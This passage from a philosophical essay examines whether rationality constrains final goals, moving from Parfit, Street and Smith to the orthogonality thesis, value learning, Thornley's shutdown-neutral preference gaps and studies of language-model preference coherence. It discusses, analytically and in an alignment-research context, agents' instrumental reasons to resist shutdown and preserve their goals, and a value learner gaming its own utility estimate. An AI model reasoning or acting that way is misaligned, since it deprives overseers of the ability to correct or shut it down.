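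| Operation on Wednesday, two headaches | 4 | 4 |

On Monday he moves the operation to Tuesday, because 1 is less than 2. On Tuesday he moves it back, because 4 is less than 11. He ends up with the operation he started with and two headaches. On both days, he considers this outcome worse than leaving the booking alone.

If he knows on Monday what he will do on Tuesday, he won't change the date. But even with this foresight, he can end up with needless pain. Suppose the operation is already booked for Tuesday, and on Monday the clinic offers to make the booking final in exchange for one headache. If he refuses, he will postpone the operation on Tuesday and have 3 units of pain on Wednesday and Thursday. If he accepts, the only pain he cares about on Monday is the headache, which is 1 unit, so he accepts. Yet he could have had the same Tuesday operation without the headache by refusing the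 offer and then not postponing.

The man pays for something he could have kept for free, as the pizza customer does in Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump. But the money pump argument assumes the agent's preferences stay the same, and the axioms apply to preferences at a single time. Like Pitis's procrastinator, the man has coherent preferences every day and still can't rely on himself to carry out a plan.

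### One goal, two goals or two agents

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks the man's irrationality is much less obvious once we imagine his life in detail. In her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she describes Hortense, who has the same pattern of concern. On Monday, Hortense has to plot to stop her Tuesday self from cancelling the operation, and on Tuesday she tries to undo the plot. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, grants that it is almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday. We might then wonder whether Monday's Hortense is wronging someone rather than being foolish about her own life.

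We could describe Hortense in at least three ways. One is that she has a single odd goal that never changes: to avoid any pain that is happening now or won't happen on a Tuesday. "Now" refers to a different day each morning, so the same goal produces different rankings on different days. Someone who always cares most about today also has a goal of this kind, and no axiom forbids it.

Or we could say that her goal changes twice a week, when Tuesday begins and when it ends. People's terminal goals do change, and that isn't irrational in itself. But Hortense learns nothing at midnight that could explain the change, and she knows in advance that the new goal will last only a day.

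If instead two agents share her body, each may be perfectly rational, and the wasted headaches result from a conflict between them. This explains the plotting but not much else. Tuesday's Hortense remembers everything that Monday's Hortense did and agrees with her about the other six days. She also doesn't care about next Tuesday, so the Tuesday selves don't share a goal, and we would need to posit a new agent every week. The first description is simpler, since a single rule accounts for everything she does.

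None of these descriptions shows a violation of the four axioms. A critic could call Hortense inconsistent only by requiring consistency over time, and by that standard anyone whose bias towards the present makes them put off planned work is inconsistent too. A lack of consistency over time also doesn't explain what seems wrong with the man. If he didn't care about pain on Tuesdays even while he was feeling it, he would rank his options the same way every day and never undo his plans, yet his preference for agony on Tuesdays would seem no more sensible.

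Street also discusses such a person. Indy goes through regular cycles in which pain stops bothering him, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals, and these periods happen to fall on Tuesdays. If he isn't suffering then, it makes sense for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy's preference depends on how pain feels, not on the day of the week. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he no longer minded the pain. The essay tests for real indifference to Tuesdays by having him choose between two sessions in a machine that controls his whole experience. In one, he suffers intensely on Tuesday but believes it is Wednesday, so he can't detach himself. In the other, he suffers moderately on Wednesday. If he picks the Wednesday session, he does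 care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he picks the Tuesday session, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Parfit's man. But the essay relies on our intuition that choosing the Tuesday session is irrational. Someone who chooses it every time and never regrets it passes every test of consistency, so we still need to know what requirement he breaks.

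### Arbitrary distinctions

Parfit argues that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, whereas Hume thought that reason deals only with truth and falsity. For Parfit, a person's reason for acting is usually some feature of the thing desired, rather than a desire. For example, someone reads a book because it is witty. Parfit concludes that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.

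Parfit rarely calls a preference irrational. He thinks nobody is irrational for loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk, and he calls Thomas Nagel's example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon "an excellent whim". Someone might have a good reason to choose the worse of two pains, perhaps as a penance or to strengthen their will. But the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays prefers the worse pain only because it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks that is not a reason.

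Parfit's other examples also involve arbitrary lines. One man cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. He would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months than two weeks in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another man gives generously to disaster victims who live less than a mile from his home and does nothing for those a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit doesn't think it irrational to care more about one's own community, and he allows that it may be defensible to care gradually less about more distant pains. He objects to a sudden change in concern where nothing about the suffering changes.

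The man who discounts everything after a year will also undo his own plans. Two months later, both ordeals are less than a year away, so he will pay to switch to the shorter one. But the man who helps only his neighbors has no such problem as long as he doesn't move. So inconsistency over time can't be what is wrong in all of these cases.

Being conventional also can't be what makes the lines arbitrary. Shaking hands with the right hand is a convention, and wanting to follow it isn't irrational. The phases of the moon are natural, but ignoring pain whenever the moon is full seems as irrational as ignoring it on Tuesdays. To call a line arbitrary, we have to judge that the difference it marks doesn't matter. In effect, Parfit imposes a requirement of indifference like Broome's, and a Humean will ask why the man should accept it when the difference matters to him.

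In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit distinguished procedural rationality, which concerns how we deliberate, from substantive rationality, which concerns what we choose. Someone is procedurally rational if they fully imagine the effects of their actions, avoid wishful thinking and estimate probabilities well. A requirement to care about what happens on future Tuesdays seems to be substantive.

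The philosopher Michael Smith's work suggests that the distinction is less clear. *Smith on Parfit* (2009), a commentary on one of Smith's articles, quotes a principle that if people want several things for their own sake, and only an arbitrary distinction separates these from some further thing, they must want the further thing too. The principle doesn't mention any particular goal. Like transitivity, it requires people with certain attitudes to have another one, and Smith (2010), in *Desires, Values, Reasons, and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, treats rules of this kind as procedural. Yet it would require a man who wants to avoid pain on every day except Tuesday to want to avoid it on Tuesdays too.

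*Smith on Parfit* asks what it means to say that we can't distinguish the objects of two desires. If it means that they are the same proposition in two languages, the principle is true but trivial. Pain on Tuesday and pain on Wednesday are different propositions, so whether the principle applies to them depends on whether the difference is arbitrary, and deciding that looks like a substantive judgement about pain.

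A defender of the principle could reply that the same is true of reasoning about facts. A person who has seen the sun rise every day but expects it not to rise next Tuesday is reasoning badly, although the exception breaks no rule of logic. If good inductive reasoning is procedural even though it requires us to recognize arbitrary exceptions, then treating similar pains alike is procedural too. This reply shows that the principle could be procedural, but not that it is correct. We can check next Tuesday whether the sun rises, but we have no similar way to check a terminal goal.

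Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, also tries to derive a desire to avoid agony from coherence alone. The argument has four steps:

1. A fully rational person has two capacities, to form beliefs for good reasons and to achieve what they desire, and uses both fully.
2. These capacities can conflict. For example, wishful thinking can satisfy a desire at the expense of good reasoning.
3. To prevent such conflicts, a fully coherent person must want, for its own sake and above other things, to protect these capacities in themselves and in others, now and in the future.
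4. Agony undermines both capacities, so a fully coherent person wants to avoid all present and future agony.

If the argument works, it applies to agony on Tuesdays. But "coherent" here means much more than satisfying the four axioms. The third step is also doubtful, because the man could resolve conflicts between his capacities on six days a week and not care about them on future Tuesdays. Smith again needs the ban on arbitrary distinctions to rule that out. The argument also covers only pain severe enough to stop someone from thinking or acting effectively, so it wouldn't apply to a man who preferred moderate pain on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday.

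### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick, in chapter 5 of *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), also wanted to go beyond Hume without listing the things that people must want. He kept the standard axioms and added further conditions on rational preferences, including these:

- The person prefers, other things being equal, that her preferences satisfy the axioms, and is content to have the preferences she has.
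- Unless she has a particular reason not to, she wants the preconditions of making choices to hold, such as being alive and able to think.
- She has no desires that she knows are impossible to fulfil.
- She formed her preferences by a process that tends to produce rational ones.

These conditions exclude some coherent goals. An agent that wants paperclips made of phlebotinum and knows that none exists satisfies the four axioms but fails the third condition. Someone who, for no particular reason, doesn't care whether she lives or dies fails the second.

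Parfit's man fares better, because he can be content with his indifference and nothing he wants is impossible. He can want to stay alive and keep his wits, yet accept a Tuesday on which he is in too much pain to think, for the particular reason that it lets him avoid pain on Wednesday. The condition about process is a more promising objection to him, since Parfit describes his indifference as "a bare fact". But Hume's man who exercises to stay healthy can't explain why he hates pain either. If a terminal goal must have a good origin, we need to know which origins are good, and that may be as hard as deciding which goals are good.

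### A coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a much worse agent, a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. We can assume a limit on how much suffering he could cause, which avoids problems with infinite gambles. If he ranks prospects by expected suffering, he satisfies all four axioms. His goal never changes, so he doesn't undo his own plans. He may also meet all the conditions on Nozick's list, although a critic could question how he acquired his goal.

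| Agent | Undoes his own plans | Draws an arbitrary line | Wants others to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores future Tuesdays | yes | yes | no |
| Ignores all Tuesdays | no | yes | no |
| Cares half as much after a year | yes | yes | no |
| Helps only within a mile | no | yes | no |
| Caligula | no | no | yes |

The appeal to arbitrariness therefore applies to a harmless eccentric but not to Caligula, who is equally glad when anyone else suffers. He treats his own suffering differently, but so does an ordinary egoist, and Parfit says that having no concern for others may be deplorable but not irrational. To call Caligula irrational, Parfit would have to say that suffering is worth avoiding whoever feels it, or that rationality requires us to care about other people's needs. His theory allows such a requirement, but he leaves open whether there is one.

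Smith argues that a fully coherent person must want to protect other people's capacities as well as their own, so Caligula's cruelty would itself show that he is not fully coherent. This is the hardest part of the argument to accept, because Caligula's cruelty interferes with his victims' reasoning, not his own, and it is unclear how giving it up would make his mind more coherent. Street, by contrast, thinks that an agent's reasons depend on that agent's own attitudes, and she accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people.

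We can criticize a person's goals in three ways. A person is irrational by the standard of consistency if their attitudes don't fit together, and we can establish this without knowing what is worth wanting. A person is irrational by the standard of reasons if they want something they have no reason to want, or fail to want something they have strong reason to want. This second criticism requires reasons that don't depend on what the person already cares about. The third criticism is moral: a goal may be repugnant even if the person has made no mistake in reasoning. Someone who thinks all reasons depend on the agent's attitudes can still call Caligula evil and try to stop him.

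### Whether intelligence limits final goals

Even if a goal is irrational by the standard of reasons, a very capable agent might still have it. Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A highly intelligent artificial agent could therefore want nothing except to count the grains of sand on a beach or maximize the number of paperclips.

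Bostrom's orthogonality thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal in memory, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act supports the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an intelligent agent might never form them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

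Bostrom uses Parfit's man to explain why the thesis is about intelligence rather than rationality. The man may lack the sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality requires, but he could still be faultless at choosing means to his ends, so Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether Parfit is right to call him irrational.

This is convincing for any single day, but over a week the man works against his own plans. Bostrom also argues that agents usually have an instrumental reason to stop their final goals from changing, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has it later. A clever Hortense might therefore take a drug on Monday that stopped her from minding pain on Tuesdays. Her Tuesday self would object to losing her concern about that day's pain, but she wouldn't want to protect any later Tuesday. So all her selves would be glad for the drug to work on future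 Tuesdays. Greater intelligence would make her consistent, but she still wouldn't care about future Tuesdays.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how writers on AI risk use the thesis. Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that they think the usual argument relies on two meanings of "intelligence". The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, which includes every human cognitive ability. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. Human cognitive abilities include ethical reasoning, so a generally superintelligent agent could reflect on its goal of making paperclips, recognize that killing everyone to make them is wrong, and adopt a better goal.

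Häggström agrees that such an agent could reflect on its goal, but doubts that it would change that goal. Until it does, it would judge whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so the agent wouldn't switch. It would switch if, for example, a more powerful agent threatened to destroy it and any paperclips found unless it did, and promised to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

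Häggström replies that if the agent came to see that ecosystems matter more, its goal must have been more complicated all along, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This comes close to making his claim true by definition, which was Piper's complaint about utility maximization, because any agent that revised its final goal on reflection would turn out never to have had that goal. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that an agent with no standard besides paperclips be possible, and Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't rule that out.

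Häggström also considers an agent that wants only to win at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't realize that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström answers that if "utility" refers to the agent's own goal, the claim is false, because killing everyone without affecting any games has zero utility for the agent. A more intelligent agent would be less likely to believe a false claim. But he admits that this interpretation assumes that value depends on the agent's goals, and that objective moral truths, if they exist, could change the answer.

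In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that even knowing every moral truth wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but not from moral reasoning. A system could write excellent papers on ethics while its only final goal was to make paperclips.

One objection to this comes from moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If a superintelligence knew what it ought to do, it would be motivated to do it. These views are not unusual. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 percent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong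 and then kills everyone, internalists will conclude that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

These disagreements are partly about what "intelligent" and "rational" mean. Bostrom and Häggström call an agent intelligent if it is good at achieving its ends, while Müller and Cannon also require it to be able to assess those ends. Parfit calls an agent rational only if it responds to the reasons for having its ends. The man in Parfit's example can be intelligent in the first sense, and perhaps in the second, without being rational in Parfit's sense.

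Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without particular final goals. Drawing on evidence that includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, Peter Railton similarly suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally may be closely connected to learning to respond to the world in general. Petersen makes a related argument that an agent which has to learn its goals is led towards ethics. Against such views, Dung points out that designers can train a system to be very good at maximizing almost any reward, even one that makes it go round in circles in a video game. He leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems from such a variety of rewards.

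Smith argues that a fully rational agent must want to protect its ability to reason. This requirement doesn't rule out a paperclip maximizer's goal. The maximizer would want to protect that ability anyway, because clear thinking helps it make paperclips. It would protect other agents' reasoning only when that led to more paperclips.

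## What follows for agents whose values are not yet fixed

Unlike a paperclip maximizer, a student choosing a career or a machine halfway through its training may not yet have settled goals. Agents "grow and develop" (niplav, 2023), and may start as a collection of simpler agents that bargain with each other. Such an agent might hope that the axioms would at least narrow down what it could want.

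Suppose an agent whose values are not yet fixed has to rank ten options without ties. There are 45 pairs, and it can prefer either option in each, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of preference, or about 35 trillion. Only 10!, or 3,628,800, are transitive. If the agent settled each pair by tossing a coin, its chance of getting a consistent ranking would be about one in 9.7 million.

Transitivity therefore rules out nearly every pattern, but any option can still be the favorite. Each of the ten options comes first in 362,880 of the transitive rankings. Any single preference is also still possible, because for any two options a and b, exactly half of the rankings put a above b. The other axioms give the agent even more freedom, since it can assign the options any utilities that respect its ranking.

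An agent with unsettled values can't use the axioms to work out what to want. What it should do instead depends on whether it already has values it doesn't know about or has yet to form its values.

### An agent that doesn't know its values

Designers might build an artificial agent to pursue what its users value before it knows what that is. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a design of this kind that Bostrom adapted from Daniel Dewey. The agent considers many candidate utility functions U₁, U₂, … and estimates how likely each is to be the correct one. The value it gives to a world w is

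Û(w) = Σ P(Uᵢ is correct | w)·Uᵢ(w).

The designers supply a separate criterion for which function is correct. In Bostrom's example, the correct function is the one that fits the values he has described in an envelope, and the agent has to guess what they are.

Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in U₁ and 0.4 in U₂. It can do A, do B, or give up 1 unit of utility to find out which function is correct before choosing.

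| | If U₁ is correct | If U₂ is correct | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Do B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Find out, then choose | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent first finds out which values are in the envelope, as long as it loses less than 4 by doing so. Petersen adds that such an agent would have little incentive to harm people in the meantime, because it would think that doing so probably went against those values.

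If the agent has to act at once, it does A. But a utility function has no fixed unit, so we can double U₂ without changing the preferences it represents. B is then worth 8 and A is still worth 6, so the agent does B, although it is no more confident in U₂ than before. To choose between A and B, it needs to know how a gain measured by U₁ compares with a gain measured by U₂, and it can't work that out from its credences. The woman who wanted both knowledge and friendship needed the same kind of information to weight her goals.

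The decision to find out first is less sensitive to the units. Finding out remains the best choice if we multiply everything in the U₂ column, including the cost, by any single number between 1/6 and 13.5.

The design has other problems. Bostrom himself calls it "wildly computationally intractable". Also, the probabilities in the formula depend on the state of the world, which the agent can change. The agent might therefore score higher by bringing about a world in which an easily satisfied utility function seems correct than by satisfying a demanding one. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing" and compares it to deciding that grapes we can't reach are probably sour.

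### An agent with nothing to find out

The formula doesn't help an agent that has yet to form its values, because the agent has nothing to put into it. If the woman choosing how to spend her year hasn't decided how much knowledge matters to her compared with friendship, there is no correct weight for her to discover. She therefore can't be 60 percent confident in any particular weight, and no investigation would be worthwhile.

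She could try to supply some by asking what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had reflected on them carefully. Some philosophers think the answer determines what is valuable for a person. Her problem would then be the same as the artificial agent's, since she could assign probabilities to the possible answers.

But she may have many possible ideal selves, and they may disagree. If she reflected at the research station, she might come to think that friendship was a distraction. If she reflected at home, she might decide that she had only ever studied to impress people. Both selves could know the same facts, and each could approve of the process that produced her. That approval counts for little, because a person who has been brainwashed may also approve of the brainwashing.

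She could choose between these processes by her present standards, but she may be as undecided about how to reflect as about what to want, and she may reasonably stop trusting a method once she sees which values it produces. Asking which method her ideal self would choose is circular, because she needs a method to pick out that self. More information won't settle the matter either if Hume is right that facts alone never give anyone an end.

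Reflection could still help her wherever all her ideal selves agree. If none of them would go to sea, she has good grounds to rule it out. If she prefers one option to another only when all of them do, her preferences will be transitive but have gaps, as when she required all her goals to agree. Within those gaps she has to choose, and her choices partly determine her values.

### Whether an agent can learn a final goal

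If forming a value is just a matter of choosing, it seems arbitrary. We would like agents to be able to learn better final goals, but according to an old argument they can't, because there is no further goal to correct a final one against. Petersen illustrates the argument with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero came to value its queen more than its knights, but it will sacrifice the queen to win. It could learn the queen's value because it had a further goal, winning, by which to correct its estimates.

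An agent might correct a final goal because the goal falls short of some standard the agent holds, but then that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If the agent has no such standard, the change is arbitrary, like the effect of a blow to the head, and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma in his earlier paper, *Superintelligence as superethical*.

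Yet people do seem to learn what to want. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge stops caring about money and starts caring about good cheer, and most readers think he has improved. A defender of the dilemma can say that Scrooge always wanted happiness and has only found a better way to get it. But happiness is a vague goal. Aristotle remarked that calling it the chief good is a platitude until we say more clearly what it is. Working out what happiness consists in is hard to distinguish from choosing a new final goal.

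Specificationism is the view that we can reason about final goals by making vague ones more precise. Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins wrote the key papers, and Elijah Millgram describes such reasoning as "filling in overly abstract ends". Someone who wants a good life might consider whether it has to include children. She can ask whether a life with children fits with her other wants and with what she believes about herself, even though having children isn't a means to a good life that she has already defined.

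Petersen answers the dilemma by proposing that the agent's standard is coherence, in his broad sense of an overall fit between beliefs and desires. In the earlier paper he argues that this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal. In the later one he compares seeking coherence to planning the tables at a wedding. The host scores each pair of guests by how well they get along and looks for the arrangement with the highest total, and no guest has a reserved seat. Similarly, if a desire for grapes conflicts with a belief that they are out of reach, the agent may revise either one, depending on what else she wants and believes.

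In the later paper, Petersen also concedes that we could call maximal coherence the agent's "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal". He adds that no agent could seek coherence alone, because it must have other wants to fit together. On this account, an agent has one goal that it can't learn, but that goal leaves most of what it will want undecided.

It may leave too much undecided. Petersen discusses the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and accepting an offer from Harvard. When the philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that he apply his own theories, Raiffa is said to have replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Petersen invents scores for the two jobs.

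| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard ranks higher with one set of weights and Columbia with the other. Both rankings satisfy the axioms, so only coherence in Petersen's broader sense could favor one set of weights. He thinks one set is usually better, because otherwise we wouldn't agonize over such decisions. But we might agonize over a decision just because it matters to us, even if it has no right answer.

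Raiffa and his wife scored and weighed ten objectives. They then committed themselves in every way except formally and waited a week to see how they slept. If they slept well, they may have discovered what they already wanted, or they may have come to want it by living with the decision. It is hard to see how they could have told the difference.

### From vague goals to ethics

In the earlier paper, Petersen uses specificationism to argue that a superintelligence might become ethical without anyone programming it to. The argument goes roughly as follows:

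1. Most final goals are too vague to program in full. An agent told to maximize paperclips doesn't know whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold paper, or clips in a simulated world.
2. The agent must therefore learn what its goal is, by looking for the most coherent way to specify it.
3. Coherence requires the agent to cooperate with its future selves, unlike Hortense, who plots every Monday against her Tuesday self.
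4. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between the agent's future selves and its descendants.
5. The same connection extends backwards to the people who designed the agent, so their goals bear on what its goal is. It will realize that they wanted useful paperclips, which requires there to be paper and people to use them.
6. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the agent must find a goal that coheres with everyone's. Petersen thinks reasoning of this kind plausibly is ethical reasoning.

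The fifth step is the weakest. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to make its successors want them too, because that will lead to more paperclips. It has no similar reason to adopt the goals of its predecessors. Many people know what their parents wanted them to become and want something else. Petersen can reply that the agent's goal is still vague, so it needs guidance about what the goal means. But the agent could also take its instructions literally or pick whichever specification is easiest to satisfy, and it isn't clear that either would be less coherent than following its predecessors' goals.

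The lack of a sharp line in the fourth step also doesn't imply equal concern for all goals. An agent could care gradually less about other people's goals the more remotely they were connected to its own, just as someone might care gradually less about pains the more distant they are.

Petersen accepts that Gibbard's coherent Caligula is possible, so his argument depends on the agent starting with a goal that it needs to specify. He himself raises the further objection that a designer might instead define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size. If an agent with such a simple goal could become superintelligent, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

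Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. If the argument's six steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 percent, which seems high for the fifth. In a footnote to the later paper, he calls the argument the best comfort he could offer in response to Bostrom, and says that the "comfort was pretty cold".

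The later paper relies on design instead. Yudkowsky has pointed out that an agent rewarded only for producing smiles might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Petersen would therefore reward it for many simple things, including smiles, laughter, people's reports that they are happy, and the absence of coercion, and limit how far it could trade one for another. He hopes the agent would then infer that happiness underlies them all. Finding the right mixture would normally take trial and error, but he warns that with a superintelligence there might be no chance to correct the first error.

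### Settling values early or leaving gaps

An agent that is still forming its values could settle them quickly or keep its options open. The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 how to represent a preference for flexibility. In a simple version of his model, a person will have one of several possible tastes s when the time comes to choose, and the value of a menu M is

V(M) = Σ p(s)·max u(x, s),

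where the maximum is over the options x in M. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she will come to care only about knowledge and a 40 percent chance that she will care only about friendship. If the station and her home town are each worth 10 to her when they match her taste and 0 otherwise, committing to the station now is worth 6, committing to her home town is worth 4, and keeping both open is worth 10. The arithmetic is the same as for the agent with the envelope, but she doesn't need a fact about what she already values. She needs only a prediction of what she will want.

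The woman also has to care whether her later tastes are satisfied. An agent that already has a final goal will usually try to stop it from changing, so it would treat a future self with different tastes as a threat. She has no settled goal to protect, so she has less reason to restrict her future choices. But waiting has drawbacks too, because a friendship or a career in research takes years to build. She can also value flexibility without having preferential gaps, since she can compare every pair of menus.

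Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that a person who has to act before her values are settled needn't pretend to have resolved the conflict. She can keep every utility function she hasn't ruled out and choose any option that is best according to at least one of them. Suppose option A scores (10, 0) for knowledge and friendship, B scores (0, 10), and C scores (4, 4). If she required both goals to agree, she couldn't rank C against A or B. But if her weights for the two goals add up to 1, either A or B will always score at least 5, while C will always score 4. Levi's rule therefore forbids C, because it isn't best under any weighting, and she can reject this compromise without settling her values.

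Thornley, who writes as EJT, has proposed deliberately giving artificial agents gaps in their preferences. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would rather earn $5 than $4 before a shutdown at noon, but would have no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight. This must be a gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent agent would resist the earlier shutdown if it could earn one more dollar that way. To train agents to have this gap, Thornley suggests reducing an agent's reward when it keeps choosing the same length of time.

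The proposal gives designers a reason to want incomplete preferences, whatever rationality requires, but it works only if the preferences stay incomplete. Thornley's rule against money pumps can gradually make an agent act as if its preferences were complete, so designers would need to check that the agent's past choices didn't lead it to favor later shutdown over earlier shutdown.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and deny that rationality requires coherence across all of an agent's choices. They suggest building AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't fit a single utility function across tasks. This approach resembles Kim's standard for judging one decision at a time. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a machine that infers a utility function from someone's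 choices may attribute to her a ranking she hasn't yet formed.

Settling values also risks changing them. Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for coming to see many separate values as instances of a simpler and broader one. For example, the woman might decide that she liked knowledge, friendship and adventure for their novelty. This would explain many of her past choices, but acting on it would also mean replacing her old friends with new ones. Ngo worries that an artificial agent could similarly reinterpret the values it learned in training, with results its designers never intended.

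A weighted sum of three goals is just as coherent as a single goal, so the axioms don't require this kind of simplicity. Petersen expects a similar search for unity to lead a superintelligence towards ethics, whereas Ngo fears it could lead away from what people value. Both outcomes are possible, because several simple principles may fit an agent's original values about equally well but imply very different choices in new situations.

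An agent with no reason to prefer one weighting of its goals over another therefore gains little by inventing weights just to make its preferences complete. Gustafsson would disagree, but even an agent with incomplete preferences can reject any option that is worse for all its goals.

### How consistent language models are

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

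In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent we would expect from coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, which is weaker than satisfying all four axioms. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ², so that

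P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit was better for larger language models. In these models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires.

The larger models were also less favorable to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This might suggest that their values are already settled, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the result doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

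Other tests have found few cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000. The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding another option shouldn't change how two options compare. This condition differs from the independence axiom, despite the similar name.

The format of such tests can hide incoherence. A forced choice between "A" and "B" can't reveal a preferential gap. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) handles this better by counting answers such as "incomparable" as violations of completeness. But for its tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximize money, so those tests measure how consistently a model follows an instruction rather than what it prefers.

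Combining answers can also make preferences look more consistent than they are. Suppose a model answers two sets of questions about options a, b and c, with these probabilities.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a over b | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses b over c | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Chooses c over a | 60% | 10% | 35% |

Its more probable choices form a cycle in each set, but the averages rank a above b, b above c, and a above c. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real models. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders.

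In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. In only 8 sets was the model at least 90 percent likely to follow a ranking on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

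Still, 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ possible patterns of choices, and only 5,040 of them, or about one in 416, are transitive. A model choosing at random would probably not have produced a consistent ranking in any of the 60 sets.

But a model can be consistent for the wrong reason. If the questions always list the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the options will reverse it. In 26 of 30 comparisons, changing only the order of the options changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity. In one of Grok's sets, the breach of principle it had ranked worst became the second least serious. Like the student who compared job offers, the models often seem to have had no settled ranking before they saw the question. However, Wasson and colleagues did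 not let the models reason before answering, and a model that can reason may answer differently.

Inconsistent answers might instead come from several rankings that are each consistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people to sacrifice in a traffic accident. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking produces this cycle, however noisy the choices are.

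Chawla and colleagues used a stricter condition to test whole sets of answers. If a model chooses i over j and j over k at least half the time, it should choose i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed, the models violated this condition more than a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every item could explain. This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, because choices involving an outcome with a very uncertain utility can violate the condition even when the average utilities form one ranking.

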